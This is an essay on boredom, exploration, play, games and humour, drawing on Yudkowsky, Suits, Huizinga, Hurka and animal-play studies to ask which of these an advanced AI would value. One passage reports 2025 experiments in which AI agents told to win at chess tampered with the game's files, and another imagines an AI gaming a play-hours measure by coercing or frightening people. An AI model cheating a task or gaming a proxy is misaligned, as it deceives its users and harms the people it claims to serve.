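Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys its games, each of which seems different to it. One day it becomes able to watch its own code running. It sees that it has been doing the same thing all along, evaluating positions, sorting the possible moves and picking the best, and it gets bored with chess. He has a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that fully understanding intelligence would bore him in the same way. As a solution, he proposes that a mind able to edit itself could exempt its own workings from boredom. He made the same suggestion in 2002, observing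 that the part of the brain that handles vision doesn't get bored with its work.

This is an account of how boredom should work in the long run, and Yudkowsky doubts that it describes the actual human emotion. Some readers preferred a simpler rule, that people do not get bored with things they do unconsciously or as a means to something else. The rule fits breathing and jumping in Super Mario, but it fails for assembly-line work, which is a means to a wage and notoriously boring. Yudkowsky's account seems to handle this case better, since the worker stopped learning anything years ago.

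### Why an optimiser would not get bored

People presumably evolved to feel bored because boredom made them try new things, some of which turned out to be useful. But people now want novelty for its own sake. Someone who has found the best restaurant in town will sometimes eat elsewhere, even when they expect a slightly worse dinner. An AI that wanted only good dinners would do so only if it thought it might find a better restaurant.

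Yudkowsky writes that a paperclip maximiser would at first devote a lot of its resources to looking for better ways to gather materials and make paperclips, while repeating the best method it had found so far. As the search turned up smaller and smaller improvements, it would shift resources from searching to making paperclips, until it did almost nothing else. People often object that such a machine would eventually get bored. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), replies that an AI would not feel boredom by default, and that if it did, it would not be bored by the things that bore us.

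Yudkowsky imagines aliens who count two games as different if the pixels have slightly different shades. They would never be bored, but a human visitor would see the same game across most of their civilisation. Other aliens might tire of things so quickly that they never played any game long enough to get good at it. We might also value their world less than ours, even though it contained more novelty.

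### Exploration and exploitation

The trade-off between exploration and exploitation is the choice between looking for something better and using the best option found so far. In the textbook version, an AI has a limited number of pulls on a row of levers. The levers give different rewards on average, and the reward from each pull is partly random.

Suppose an AI has two levers and *T* pulls. A simple rule, explore-then-commit, is to try both levers for the first *n* pulls and then stick with whichever has done better. Exploring loses up to about *n* in reward, since many of those pulls go to the worse lever. But if the AI commits too early, it may pick the wrong lever through bad luck. The error in an average shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, so the AI can easily confuse two levers whose average rewards differ by about that much. Repeating that mistake for the rest of its pulls loses about *T*/√*n*.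 The total loss, *n* + *T*/√*n*, is smallest when *n* is around *T*^(2/3), ignoring constants.

With a million pulls, then, the AI should explore for about 10,000 of them, or 1%. With a billion, it should explore for about a million, or 0.1%. A longer future justifies more exploration in total, but a smaller share of the time. These figures apply when the levers are about as hard to tell apart as they can be while the choice between them still matters. If one lever is obviously better, the AI needs to explore less.

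*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the supplement, applies the same idea to a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It cannot calculate which recipe is best, so it has to try them. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible cheesecake, never making the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time, even though it would understand that a human would find this dull.

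The supplement presents this as a simplified example, not a forecast. It also addresses the worry that such a mind would stagnate and miss some useful technology. With a whole galaxy of material to use, the superintelligence would have investigated every technology with any chance of helping.

The conclusion depends on what the superintelligence wants. The example assumes that the value of the cheesecakes adds up, that tastes stay the same once learned, and that repetition makes nothing worse. If a thousandth slice of one recipe were worth less than the first, the superintelligence would keep changing recipes, just as diminishing returns kept some devotion in the budget. So an AI could develop varied habits without valuing novelty for its own sake. But it might learn nothing from the variety, which would still be limited to cheesecake.

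### Whether working agents need something like boredom

The writer John David Pressman thinks boredom works more like a control on the whole system than like one more item on a list of likings, such as a taste for fat. Language models produce text one piece at a time, each conditional on what came before. Once a model has repeated a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and sometimes it gets stuck on one word. An AI agent built on such a model needs some way to break out of these loops, and Pressman suggests that boredom is much the same thing on longer timescales. It might also be a drive to explore more when learning slows down. He expects practically every working agent to have some version of this. Allowing for versions that people would not find valuable, he gives a roughly 90% chance that AI successors would get bored in a way we would recognise as worth having, though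 he marks the figure as uncertain.

According to Scientific American, some AI researchers have also argued that a machine may need a boredom module to learn well on its own, because it would then abandon activities that failed to meet its expectations.

*Against Against Boredom*, a reply to a proposal to edit boredom out of people, explains the benefit of boredom with a toy agent. The agent tries to keep as many future possibilities open as it can, and it feels pleasure when their number rises and pain when it falls. Eventually it reaches the top of a small hill, where any step would reduce that number. If it stays there, the number doesn't change, so it feels neither pleasure nor pain and has no reason to leave. If staying put is slightly painful, it will set off again and may find a higher hill. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, makes some bad moves for the same reason. Editing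 out the pain would make the agent feel better but wouldn't open up any more possibilities.

All this makes it likely that a capable AI would have some way to escape repetitive behaviour. Yudkowsky can agree, since his paperclip maximiser explores too. He and Pressman differ on whether the AI would still want novelty once it had nothing more to gain from it. One reader told Pressman that a paperclip maximiser with loop prevention is still a paperclip maximiser. The cheesecake eater repeats itself by choice, after exploring the alternatives thoroughly. A device that stops a model from repeating its words may still allow paraphrases, which is rather like changing the colour of the pixels.

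Pressman's case is stronger if training turns a useful habit into something an AI wants for its own sake, as evolution seems to have done with us. According to the supplement, this might happen with curiosity in language models, but many AIs able to change themselves would replace such a drive with a more efficient calculation. An AI that valued the drive for its own sake would have a reason to keep it. Pressman's 90% seems too high for the fairly specific taste Yudkowsky describes, but he gives a good reason to think future AI systems might have something like it.

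### Whether the search should ever stop

Explore-then-commit also assumes that the levers never change. If they changed completely every thousand pulls, nothing the AI had learned earlier would help, and the same rule would call for about 100 pulls of exploration in each thousand, or 10% of its time, for as long as the changes continued. A reader of *Against Against Boredom* applies this point to survival in general, arguing that the only safe course is to keep searching because the dinosaurs did very well in one environment and then it changed.

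Even when the levers stay the same, better rules than explore-then-commit never commit completely. At longer and longer intervals, they go back to the lever that looks worse, in case it only looks worse because of early bad luck. Searching for novelty can also be a good way to reach a goal. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) cites work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley in which a search for novelty worked better than a search aimed directly at the objective.

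An AI may have good reason to explore forever if its world keeps changing, which might happen because of rivals or people. An AI that had taken control of its surroundings would have less reason to explore, because it would face fewer surprises and its best methods would become obsolete less often. Restlessness can also do harm. For example, a professional poker player in a year-long losing streak usually does best to keep playing the strategy she has good reason to think is right.

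More importantly, the AI would explore only what was relevant to its own aims. A cheesecake eater whose ingredients kept changing would keep inventing recipes, but it would have no reason to write a song or leave ingredients for anyone else. The case for continued search therefore gives reason to think permanent repetition is less likely, but little reason to think the AI would preserve the things that people find interesting.

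### Whether people want this kind of novelty

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, asked whether it describes human boredom or only Yudkowsky's own. He said many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. They like a new car every year and a promotion every two, but Hanson thinks this is because novelty is a sign of status, not because they expect to learn anything from the car.

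Other readers made the same complaint more mildly. One compared people who enjoy thousands of rounds of the racing game Mario Kart with people who always want the newest of the long, elaborate Final Fantasy games. Bowling is simple and repetitive, and plenty of people love it. Another reader wondered why Yudkowsky would carve only one table leg when a table needs four.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy define fun in a way that covers the bowlers. They count an activity as fun for a particular mind if that mind can take in the information involved and either the information is new or the mind enjoys processing it. A biologist who uses her usual methods to find an unknown beetle has novelty fun. Someone who returns to a favourite painting in a different mood has process fun, even if they notice no new details. Ziesche and Yampolskiy add that novelty alone is not enough, since many new facts are boring.

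The surveys described earlier somewhat support Hanson, since stimulation ranked low and even most of the effective altruists did not report valuing continued learning for its own sake. One reader replied to Hanson that ordinary lives vary more from year to year than they appear to, and that most people would find it unbearable if their lives became as repetitive as a single level of a video game. This is probably right too, and people may want some novelty, though much less than Yudkowsky does.

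Hanson's doubt matters more for an AI that is trying to look after people than for a rogue one. If a caring AI took Fun Theory as its definition of a good life, it might press contented bowlers to take up harder hobbies. A rogue AI would be no safer if Hanson were right, because a paperclip maximiser would neglect bowling and group theory alike. The Mario Kart reader also raised a question of fairness. People who want ever more complex fun may need ever more resources to get it, and it is not obvious that people with simpler tastes should accept a smaller share.

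### Boredom and immortality

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought no amount of novelty would be enough for a person who lived forever. *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2021) sets out Williams's argument and the main replies. Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a fictional woman from a play and an opera, who has been 42 for 300 years. She is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her.

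Williams distinguishes desires that are conditional on being alive from those he calls categorical, which give a person a reason to go on living. The desire for a good meal is conditional and gives nobody such a reason. Usual examples of categorical desires are the desires to finish a book, fight for justice and be a loving partner. He argues that a future life is worth having only if the person living it is really oneself and if it offers some hope of satisfying one's present categorical desires. Over an endless life, either these desires stop motivating the person, as happened to Makropulos, or new ones replace them and the person who enjoys the future is somebody else.

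The second possibility is a problem for Yudkowsky's plan. In *Complex Novelty*, people stay interested by becoming more intelligent and leaving their old challenges behind. He thinks it sad that they would have to move on after exploring only a tiny fraction of what each level offers. Williams might say that after enough of these changes, they would no longer be the same people.

Critics have attacked both halves of the argument. People's personalities change a lot between youth and old age, but we don't usually conclude that the young person no longer exists, and it is hard to see why a longer life should be different. Some philosophers also think people can have categorical desires for things they can never completely obtain or can repeat indefinitely. Others say that whether an immortal would get bored depends on the person. Hanson's contented winners, if they exist, might stay content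 much longer than Makropulos did.

Mitchell-Yellin thinks that both sides pay too much attention to desire. He prefers to ask about values, which involve thinking that something is good, having feelings about how it fares and being disposed to protect it. On this view, the greatest threat to a long life is that the world will stop offering the things a person values, not that life will become repetitive. Someone devoted to a dying language could face this when the last other speaker died, even if their own interest was still fresh. An AI that neglected human values could cause this loss for everyone at once, within an ordinary lifespan.

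### An AI that solves every problem for people

A rogue AI would use up the things people need for challenges, while a helpful one might remove the challenges themselves. Imagine an AI that wants to make people's lives easier and uses the number of their problems it solves as a proxy. It cures diseases and mends roofs, but it also finishes crosswords and proves the theorem a mathematician has been working on since her twenties. Each of these raises the proxy.

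*31 Laws of Fun* argues that letting people decline an AI's help is not always enough to preserve a challenge, because an easy way around it makes it feel less real, even to people who refuse to take it. Yudkowsky also thinks it can be unkind to tell people truths they were about to discover for themselves, and that most people would dislike being overshadowed by vastly superior minds. He suggests keeping such minds well away from the activities in which people compete and achieve things. An AI might help choose good rules for the world, the same for everybody, and then leave people to run their own lives within them.

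He may overstate how much damage an unused shortcut does. People still walk up Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, though a railway runs to the top, and they still play chess, though computers have been better than every human player for decades. They accept the obstacle because they want the activity it makes possible. This is harder to do with a cure or a bridge, since part of the point is that somebody needs it. A reader of *Complex Novelty* made a similar point about knowledge. If people could effortlessly copy an insight into their brains, working it out slowly would feel like pretending that the quick way did not exist.

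In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom supposes that people develop very powerful AI safely and govern it well, and asks what they would then do with themselves. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, because people could turn to leisure. But a lot of leisure also has a practical purpose. People exercise partly to stay healthy, and a drug might do that better. They browse in shops to find things they like, and an AI might know their tastes better than they do. Even some of the reasons for raising one's own children would weaken if machines could do more of it, and do it better.

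Bostrom thinks that advanced enough technology could easily remove the feeling of boredom. A life might still be boring even if the person living it is fascinated, as Yudkowsky believes Peer's is. Bostrom worries less than Yudkowsky about how much of value would remain. He thinks people could still have great pleasure, experience beauty and understanding, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals that require their own effort. Other people and shared traditions could also give them purposes that a machine could not take over. For example, if a friend wants a birthday poem that you wrote yourself, a better poem by an AI will not do.

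These answers work well for poems and mountains, since there can always be another birthday to write for, and one person's climb does not stop others from climbing the same mountain. They work less well for discovery, because only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. If an AI published proofs of every result within human reach, mathematicians could still enjoy working through them, but they could no longer discover anything nobody knew. Holding the proofs back would preserve that chance, but it might also delay a medicine that depended on one of the results. An AI that respected both the mathematicians and the patients would have to decide which proofs to withhold.

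## Play and games

A mathematician with nothing left to discover could still play chess, because a game does not have to produce anything useful. In *Homo Ludens*, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga (1949) defined play in general as a free activity that stands consciously outside ordinary life, absorbs the player completely and brings no material profit. It has its own limits of time and place, and it follows rules.

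Freedom matters most in this definition. Huizinga writes that "play to order is no longer play", only an imitation of it, and that a player can always stop. Players can be entirely serious about play even though it stands outside ordinary life. Huizinga tells of a four-year-old playing trains at the front of a row of chairs. The boy knew they were chairs but was serious about the train, and when his father hugged him, he asked his father not to kiss the engine, or the carriages wouldn't think it was real.

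*The structure and classification of games* objects that Huizinga's definition of play is both too broad and too narrow. The definition excludes activities that bring a profit, which would rule out poker for money, yet Huizinga himself mentions gamblers as people who lose themselves in play. He also counts religious ritual as play, which many worshippers would dispute.

### What makes golf a game

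The philosopher Bernard Suits defined the narrower activity of playing a game. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that games have no common feature and only resemble one another in various ways, like members of a family. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, Hurka (2019) thinks Wittgenstein gave up too quickly and that Suits found the common feature.

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, starts with the goal of a game, which in golf is to get a ball into a hole in the ground. Anyone can do this without playing golf, or describe it to someone who has never heard of the game. Suits calls it the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, meaning "game".

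Golf's rules forbid the most efficient ways of getting the ball into the hole, such as carrying it down the fairway and dropping it in. Suits calls these constitutive rules, and a golfer who breaks them is not playing golf. He distinguishes them from rules of skill, such as keeping one's eye on the ball, which a golfer can break and still be playing golf, though badly.

The remaining element of Suits's definition is the lusory attitude, which means accepting the rules because they make the game possible, as golfers do. Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, show why the definition needs this element. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is also pursuing a goal by inefficient means, but he isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he could.

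Suits sums up his definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". This covers mountain climbing, which people don't usually call a game, and leaves out Ring-a-ring o' Roses, which Suits regarded as a kind of dance. It also seems to leave out a child's tea party with an imaginary friend, because no quicker way of reaching the goal has been ruled out. The tea party is play, but not a game in Suits's sense. Hurka imagines the reverse case, a professional golfer who cares only about the prize money. The golfer accepts the rules because he has to play golf to get paid, so he is playing a game, but by Huizinga's definition he is at work.

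### Practice, amusement and winning

A golfer who hits two hundred balls at a driving range to correct her swing is practising. If a pill would correct it, she would take the pill and go home, while someone who loves hitting balls would stay. The two look the same to an observer, and many golfers have both motives.

Amusement is easier to separate from play. A film can amuse people who are doing nothing, and Huizinga points out that football and chess players are often deeply serious and don't want to laugh.

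Suits separates playing from winning by distinguishing three goals a runner may have in a race: crossing the line before the others, winning, and taking part. If she cuts across the infield, she can cross the line first, but she won't have won, because winning requires keeping to the rules. Similarly, in Suits's boxing example, shooting an opponent through the head keeps him down for a count of ten but doesn't win the match. The runner can take part even if she finishes last, and taking part may be most of what she came for.

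### The efficient means that a player refuses

In the budget example, play disappeared because other aims could use its resources. Suits's definition gives a further reason to expect neglect, which is that inefficiency is part of a game. An engineer can usually make a process less wasteful and keep its purpose, but removing the wasted effort from golf would remove the game. An AI that aimed to get golf balls into holes would drop them in directly, and one that aimed for low scores might just write low numbers on the scorecards.

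Even an AI that means well could mistake play for work. Suppose it sees a farmer cutting wheat by hand and a golfer walking after a ball, and wants to help both. It should buy the farmer a harvester and leave the golfer's obstacles where they are. Their behaviour may not show which of them wants the help, since both are working hard at something a machine could do in a moment. The AI would have to know what each of them thinks of the obstacles. Asking would often be enough, provided the AI's aims gave it a reason to ask.

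Suits requires a player to accept the rules knowingly, for the sake of the activity they make possible. By that standard, a chess program does not play chess, although the grandmaster it beats does. The program is an optimiser that keeps the rules perfectly, but an ordinary one does so because it considers only legal moves, and it has no easier route to checkmate that it could reject.

AI agents that can run commands on a computer can try to win a game without outplaying their opponent. In experiments in 2025, researchers told agents to win at chess against a strong engine, and some tried to tamper with the game's files. Huizinga distinguishes the cheat, who pretends to be playing, from the spoil-sport, who refuses to play and so shows everyone else how fragile the game is. An agent that alters the position and then carries on moving its pieces is a cheat. An agent that noticed the same shortcut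 but declined it because its user had asked for a game of chess would be much closer to Hurka's professional golfer, who counts as playing under Suits's definition. A machine could therefore meet that definition, though it might still have no interest in chess for its own sake.

### Why animals play

Animals were playing long before people wrote down rules for games. Huizinga describes young dogs that invite one another to play and take care not to bite hard. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) reports play in octopuses, which are very distantly related to dogs. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, a review by St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025), gives the definition biologists commonly use. Play is repeated behaviour that is rewarding in itself and not fully functional. It differs in form,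 setting or timing from the serious behaviour it resembles, and animals mostly do it when they are relaxed and safe.

Play uses energy and exposes animals to injury and predators, so biologists have looked for a benefit that would explain why it evolved. The most common suggestion, which Karl Groos made in the 1890s, is that play is practice for adult life. Other suggestions are that it is exercise, creates social bonds, trains animals to cope with surprises, or is a by-product of curiosity.

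One difficulty for the practice theory is that real foraging ought to be better practice for foraging than play is, and it also produces food. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) uses a mathematical model to test whether play could still be worthwhile. In the model, a young mammal divides its spare time between foraging, playing and resting. In the standard settings, a period of play uses 3 units of energy and a period of foraging uses 2. Play produces no food and has a 0.5 probability of improving the animal's skill, compared with 0.8 for foraging. But foraging is ten times as likely as play to get the animal killed.

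In the model, the best strategy often included some play. This held across a very wide range of settings when play improved the animal's chance of breeding, but across a much narrower range when it improved foraging skill. The model assumes that play improves some skill, and shows that practice could explain play if this is true.

Field evidence for the theory that play is practice for adult life is scarce. The University of Bristol's *Two can play that game* describes a study of wild bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Young males there play at the manoeuvres that allied adult males use to gain access to females, and those that played this way more fathered more offspring as adults. This fits the theory well, though healthier or better-connected males might both play more and breed more.

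Experiments can deal with this problem, at least in rats. Most earlier ones prevented play by isolating young rats, which also deprived them of all other contact. Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, used a cage designed to prevent only play. Males deprived of play showed impaired social and sexual behaviour as adults, but females did not.

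The findings on children are harder to interpret. St John Wallis and colleagues cite experiments in which eight weeks of pretend play, or a single nine-minute session of physical play, helped children think more flexibly. But a researcher quoted in Knowable Magazine's *Why animals play* denies that children who play more are smarter, and the article reports no definite long-term benefit from pretend play. Both sources could be right if the gains are small or soon fade.

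Play may have no single function. *Play in Elephants* calls the search for one fruitless, and Mallpress and Špinka mention a model in which frivolous play has no direct benefit but evolves because it uses up resources that competitors would otherwise get.

Huizinga distrusted all explanations of play by its usefulness. He argued that young animals could have got the same exercise from a mechanical routine, yet they have fun. A biologist could reasonably reply that the benefits of play may arrive years later, so a young animal needs some reason to play now. But Huizinga is right that the benefit is not the player's reason. Even if someone proved that play is practice for adult life, children would go on playing trains, and the fun would still matter to them for its own sake.

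### A utopia of games

Suits argues in *The Grasshopper* that playing games is the highest good, since it is what people would mainly do if they lacked nothing. The book is a philosophical dialogue whose hero, the insect from Aesop's fable, has played games all summer and would now rather starve than work. To defend himself, he describes a utopia in which people get whatever they want by snapping their fingers, whether a beautiful house or a complete scientific understanding of the universe. After a while, he says, they would go back to building houses with saws and bricks, because carpentry takes skill. Activities that used to be means to an end would become games. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* treats such artificial goals as only one good among several.

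Suits's conclusion seems too strong. People who lacked nothing would probably also spend a good deal of time with their friends, and a long friendship is not something they could get instantly. Hurka rejects the claim that games are the highest good. He defends the weaker claim that the difficulty of a good game makes success in it one intrinsic good among several.

Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficulty is good in itself. The first is that people value achievement, and difficulty is largely what makes something an achievement. Starting a successful business is an achievement, but tying a shoelace is one only if a disability makes it hard. The second builds on his objection to Nozick's experience machine, that its users lack both knowledge and achievement. He argues that if knowledge is better when one truth explains many others, achievement is similarly better when one goal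 depends on achieving many others.

He illustrates this with a deliberately artificial scoring system. Each goal a person achieves counts for 1 unit, plus 1 for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 units. Seven goals can also form a pyramid, with four at the bottom, two in the middle that each depend on two of the bottom goals, and one at the top that depends on all the rest. The bottom goals are then worth 1 unit each, the middle ones 3 each and the top one 7, for a total of 17. A round of golf has this sort of structure, since a good score depends on long drives, accurate approach shots, putting and decisions about strategy.

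Hurka's theory that difficulty adds value has some awkward cases. Genocide is difficult, but Hurka allows those troubled by this to say that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral, a restriction that still leaves room for games. He also admits that he can't easily explain why people admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests, when both are physically hard.

John Tasioulas, replying to Hurka in the second half of *Games and the Good*, argues that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. Hurka thinks rock, paper, scissors has little intrinsic value because it is so easy, but two children giggling over it in the back of a car seem to be enjoying something worth having. An AI that protected only the achievement Hurka values would keep chess and golf but might neglect this kind of play.

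### Games without stakes

Hurka accepts that the goal of golf is trivial, since whether a ball rolls into a hole makes no difference to anyone outside the game. He thinks the value of playing lies wholly in how the player reaches that goal. A scientist who cures a disease also does something difficult, but her success has further value because it produces a cure. This implies that Suits's utopians have lost something, because none of them can be the person who cured a disease, although patients are no worse off for that.

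Suits objects to the phrase "just a game". He imagines a racing driver called Mario who runs over a child because leaving the track would disqualify him. Suits argues that Mario is still playing a game, however terrible his action, because he has broken no rule of racing. He rejects the view that racing has become a kind of madness for Mario instead of a game. The example shows that people can take a game completely seriously, but hardly that they should, and Mario's action suggests a reason not to.

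A better reply is Suits's explanation that people play games because games let them develop abilities that ordinary life has no use for. A good golf swing is useful only in golf, and he thinks chess has about as much to do with military strategy as golf has with chopping wood. If nobody played games, those abilities would not exist, which would be a loss even if nothing outside the games depended on them.

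### An AI that counts hours of play

Suppose an AI tries to protect play by maximising the hours people spend on it, and forces everyone to play golf from eight each morning until dark. Play has increased by the AI's measure, but Huizinga would say it has almost disappeared, since nobody is free to stop. Under Suits's full definition, the golfers may still be playing golf, because they accept the rules so that golf can take place. A professional does the same, though to earn money rather than to avoid trouble. The golfers may therefore be playing a game without engaging in play. The AI has produced an empty substitute for play, but a rather convincing one, because the rules, scores and skill are all real.

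Huizinga's rule that play must be voluntary may be slightly too strict. A boy whose teacher orders him onto a football pitch can forget the order within ten minutes and play as happily as anyone. But this is possible because the lesson ends and he can later give up football for good.

Hours of play would be a poor measure even without compulsion. People who look after captive animals often treat play as a sign that the animals are doing well, but *Individual play patterns stimulated by a familiar object are group-driven* notes that play has also increased in unpleasant or threatening situations, in both humans and other animals. *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* says that play can accompany negative emotions as well as positive ones. An AI that discovered this might increase the hours of play by making people anxious.

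A better measure of play would count only the hours people spent playing when they could stop whenever they wanted and had something else they liked to do. That is harder to fake, though an AI could still cheat by making the alternatives dull. Giving people free time, space and company without counting the hours avoids this particular problem.

### AIs that play only with one another

AIs could value play without respecting it in others. Suppose some AIs love games. They invent thousands of them, accept the rules for the sake of playing, and would be disappointed if an AI won by editing a file. (If they competed for resources, they would not be playing in Huizinga's sense, since the contest would be for material gain.) They use all the land and energy for their tournaments, and no people are left.

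How much of value is left in such a world depends partly on which account of play is right. The world might do extremely well on Hurka's score, because the AIs' games could have hierarchies of goals far taller than any human could hold in mind, and a game can score well even if nobody enjoys it. This could be good news about the AIs, or a reason to think the score leaves something out. For Huizinga, fun is the essence of play, so the world would contain a great deal of real play if the AIs had fun, but only an elaborate imitation of it if they felt nothing.

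If AIs replaced people and played games of their own, the people who had wanted to play would still have lost everything. A parent who hopes that her children will have time for games wants her own children to play, not just someone. This objection would no longer apply if the AIs left enough room for people. Dogs and octopuses already play without us, and that takes nothing away from our games.

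## Humour

Swapping jokes is a kind of play, but unlike a game of catch, a joke can fail to amuse, and researchers still disagree about what makes things funny. The main theories are easiest to compare using a single example: "What is a good birthday present for someone who loves knitting? A sheep." A joke-writing program called Witscript produced this joke, according to *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, a University of Bern article in uniaktuell.

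### Theories of what is funny

The superiority theory holds that people laugh because they suddenly feel superior to someone else or to who they were a moment ago. Thomas Hobbes called this feeling "sudden glory". Someone who hears the sheep joke might look down on the fool who would try to wrap one. The theory explains mockery well, but nobody in this joke has to be a fool, and the answer is rather clever.

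According to relief theory, which Herbert Spencer and later Sigmund Freud developed, laughter releases nervous energy. Freud thought that a dirty or cruel joke frees the energy people normally use to suppress such thoughts. A joke about giving someone a sheep is neither dirty nor cruel, so he would have had to explain it the way he explained innocent jokes, as a saving of mental effort. The listener had begun to think about a sensible present and can now stop.

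According to incongruity theories, people laugh at things that don't fit their expectations. Many versions add that the listener must then see how the thing fits after all. Suppose the answer to a joke about a birthday present is "a sheep". A sheep is an absurd present, but it does grow wool. "A trombone" would be just as absurd, but nothing would make sense of it, and "some wool" would not be absurd at all. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) describes understanding a joke in roughly these terms, but adds that one has to see why one resolution is funnier than another. Incongruity theories do little to explain that. A good crossword clue also misleads people and then makes sense, but it usually doesn't make anyone laugh.

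In 2010, Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed that something is funny when it seems wrong and harmless at the same time, which they called a benign violation. A joke about giving a sheep to someone who lives in a flat breaks the rules about presents, but nobody has to keep the sheep. In one of their experiments, people read about a church that raffled off a huge and expensive car to attract members. Those who rarely went to church were more amused than churchgoers, presumably because they cared less about the church's dignity. The theory explains well why the same joke can delight one person and offend another. But if breaking a rule about presents is enough for a violation, it is hard to think of a joke that doesn't contain one.

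### Mirth as a reward for finding mistakes

In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams argue that mirth, the feeling of being amused, evolved to reward the effort of looking for mistaken assumptions. People have to think quickly, so they assume many things without noticing. Someone who hears about a present, for example, may assume that it will come from a shop. Most such assumptions are right, but a wrong one can lead to further mistakes. Mirth encourages people to look for such errors, much as sweetness encourages them to eat energy-rich food. Comedians, like confectioners, have learned to trigger the reward without the benefit it evolved for.

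On this account, an assumption can produce mirth only if the person picked it up without noticing, took it to be true and was using it when they discovered it was false. The discovery must also come without any strong unpleasant feeling. This explains why the joke gets worse if the teller begins by saying that most people would buy wool, because the listener then notices the assumption before it fails. It also explains why a skater who learns that the ice is too thin does not laugh, at least until later.

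Some evidence suggests that humour depends partly on surprise and that people find it rewarding. In an experiment published in 1970, the psychologist Göran Nerhardt had people lift a series of similar weights and then one that was much lighter or heavier. Many of them laughed, although nobody had told a joke. Dean Mobbs and colleagues (2003) scanned people's brains and found that funny cartoons activated reward areas more than versions with the funny detail removed. *HumorGen* (2026), a study of joke writing by language models, classifies 65% of the jokes that lost head-to-head comparisons as clichés and 22% as over-explained. Both faults make it harder to surprise a listener.

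These findings fit the incongruity theory about equally well, and none of them shows that mirth evolved to reward the discovery of mistakes. People also laugh at sketches they know by heart, when there is no mistake left to discover. A defender could say that the audience makes the old assumption again in imagination, but this makes the claim harder to test. Laughter is also weaker evidence of amusement than it may seem. The psychologist Robert Provine and his students observed 1,200 bouts of laughter in public places, and only 10–20% followed anything resembling a joke.

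### Whether a different kind of mind would have a sense of humour

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat humour as an especially clear example of a human value an AI would lack. They note that scientists still debate what humour evolved to do. It must have been useful, or a side effect of something useful, but they think its role was "incredibly specific" and depended on many accidents. They therefore do not expect that a sense of humour would survive if people gave complete power to AIs with very different goals, and they think its loss would be tragic in its own right.

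They imagine that such an AI might have strange tastes of its own rather than being cold and logical. These could include something distantly like a sense of humour, which would make no sense to people.

How specific humour's original purpose was depends on which theory of it is right. If laughter began as triumph over a rival, or as a signal that an apparent threat was harmless, it needed creatures that lived in groups and could hurt one another. But if mirth rewards the discovery of hidden mistakes, it serves a purpose almost any mind would need. An AI that has to act before it has checked everything will also make assumptions without noticing them. Disagreement about what humour is for does not show that its purpose was narrow, since scientists have also long disagreed about why animals sleep, and nearly all animals seem to do it.

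Even then, the AI only needs to find the errors. An AI ordering supplies for a knitting club might assume that "wool" means balls of wool, when the members wanted raw fleece to spin. It could find the mistake without being amused, by listing the assumptions behind the order and checking the ones that would matter most if wrong. It might also direct its effort better than people do, because mirth leads us to spend time on jokes but doesn't make checking a tax return fun.

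Developers often reward a system for correcting its own mistakes, so an AI might still come to enjoy finding them, just as it might come to enjoy novelty. If Hurley, Dennett and Adams are right, this enjoyment might even count as mirth. But the AI would be amused by its own mistakes, such as errors about file formats, and would have no reason to protect anyone else's jokes. If it ran out of mistakes, it might deliberately make trivial ones to discover. So "incredibly specific" may be too strong for the basic mechanism, but it seems about right for what people find funny and whom they like to laugh with.

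The supplement asserts without argument that losing humour would be tragic. One way to test the claim is to imagine a treatment that removed someone's sense of humour and made them better at spotting errors. If humour mattered only for finding errors, everyone should want the treatment, but most people would presumably refuse it.

### Telling jokes, being amused and caring that people laugh

An AI could produce jokes without being amused, and it could care that people laugh together without being able to joke or be amused itself. In people, too, making jokes, finding things funny and caring about others' laughter can occur separately. Someone who writes puns for greeting cards may be sick of them and still write good ones. A person reading a comic novel may laugh all evening without making a joke. A host who doesn't follow her guests' jokes may still be delighted to hear them laughing in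 the next room.

The psychologist Drew Gorenz drew part of this distinction when he told USC Today that ChatGPT can write good jokes although it cannot feel emotions. (He took it for granted that ChatGPT has no feelings. The point about jokes holds even if that turns out to be wrong.)

People seem to value humour in large part for the pleasure of laughing together. Kim and Chilton (2026) call humour "a social binding agent", and Provine estimated that people laugh about thirty times as often in company as alone. An AI that respected humour would have to protect people's opportunities to laugh together as well as the jokes themselves.

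### How well language models write jokes

Language models have been able to compete with ordinary people at short written jokes for some years. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and members of the public the same prompts, then had other people rate the jokes without knowing who wrote them. Nearly 70% of raters found ChatGPT's jokes funnier, and about 25% preferred the human ones.

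In a test published in 2025, a stand-up comedian in North Hollywood performed jokes by the AI system Witscript and by a late-night television writer, without knowing which were which. The researchers measured the loudness and length of the laughter and found no significant difference. But each of the two sets had only eight jokes, and the audiences numbered 35 and 15, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. A human comedy writer had also picked the best of Witscript's jokes, as the television writer had done with his own.

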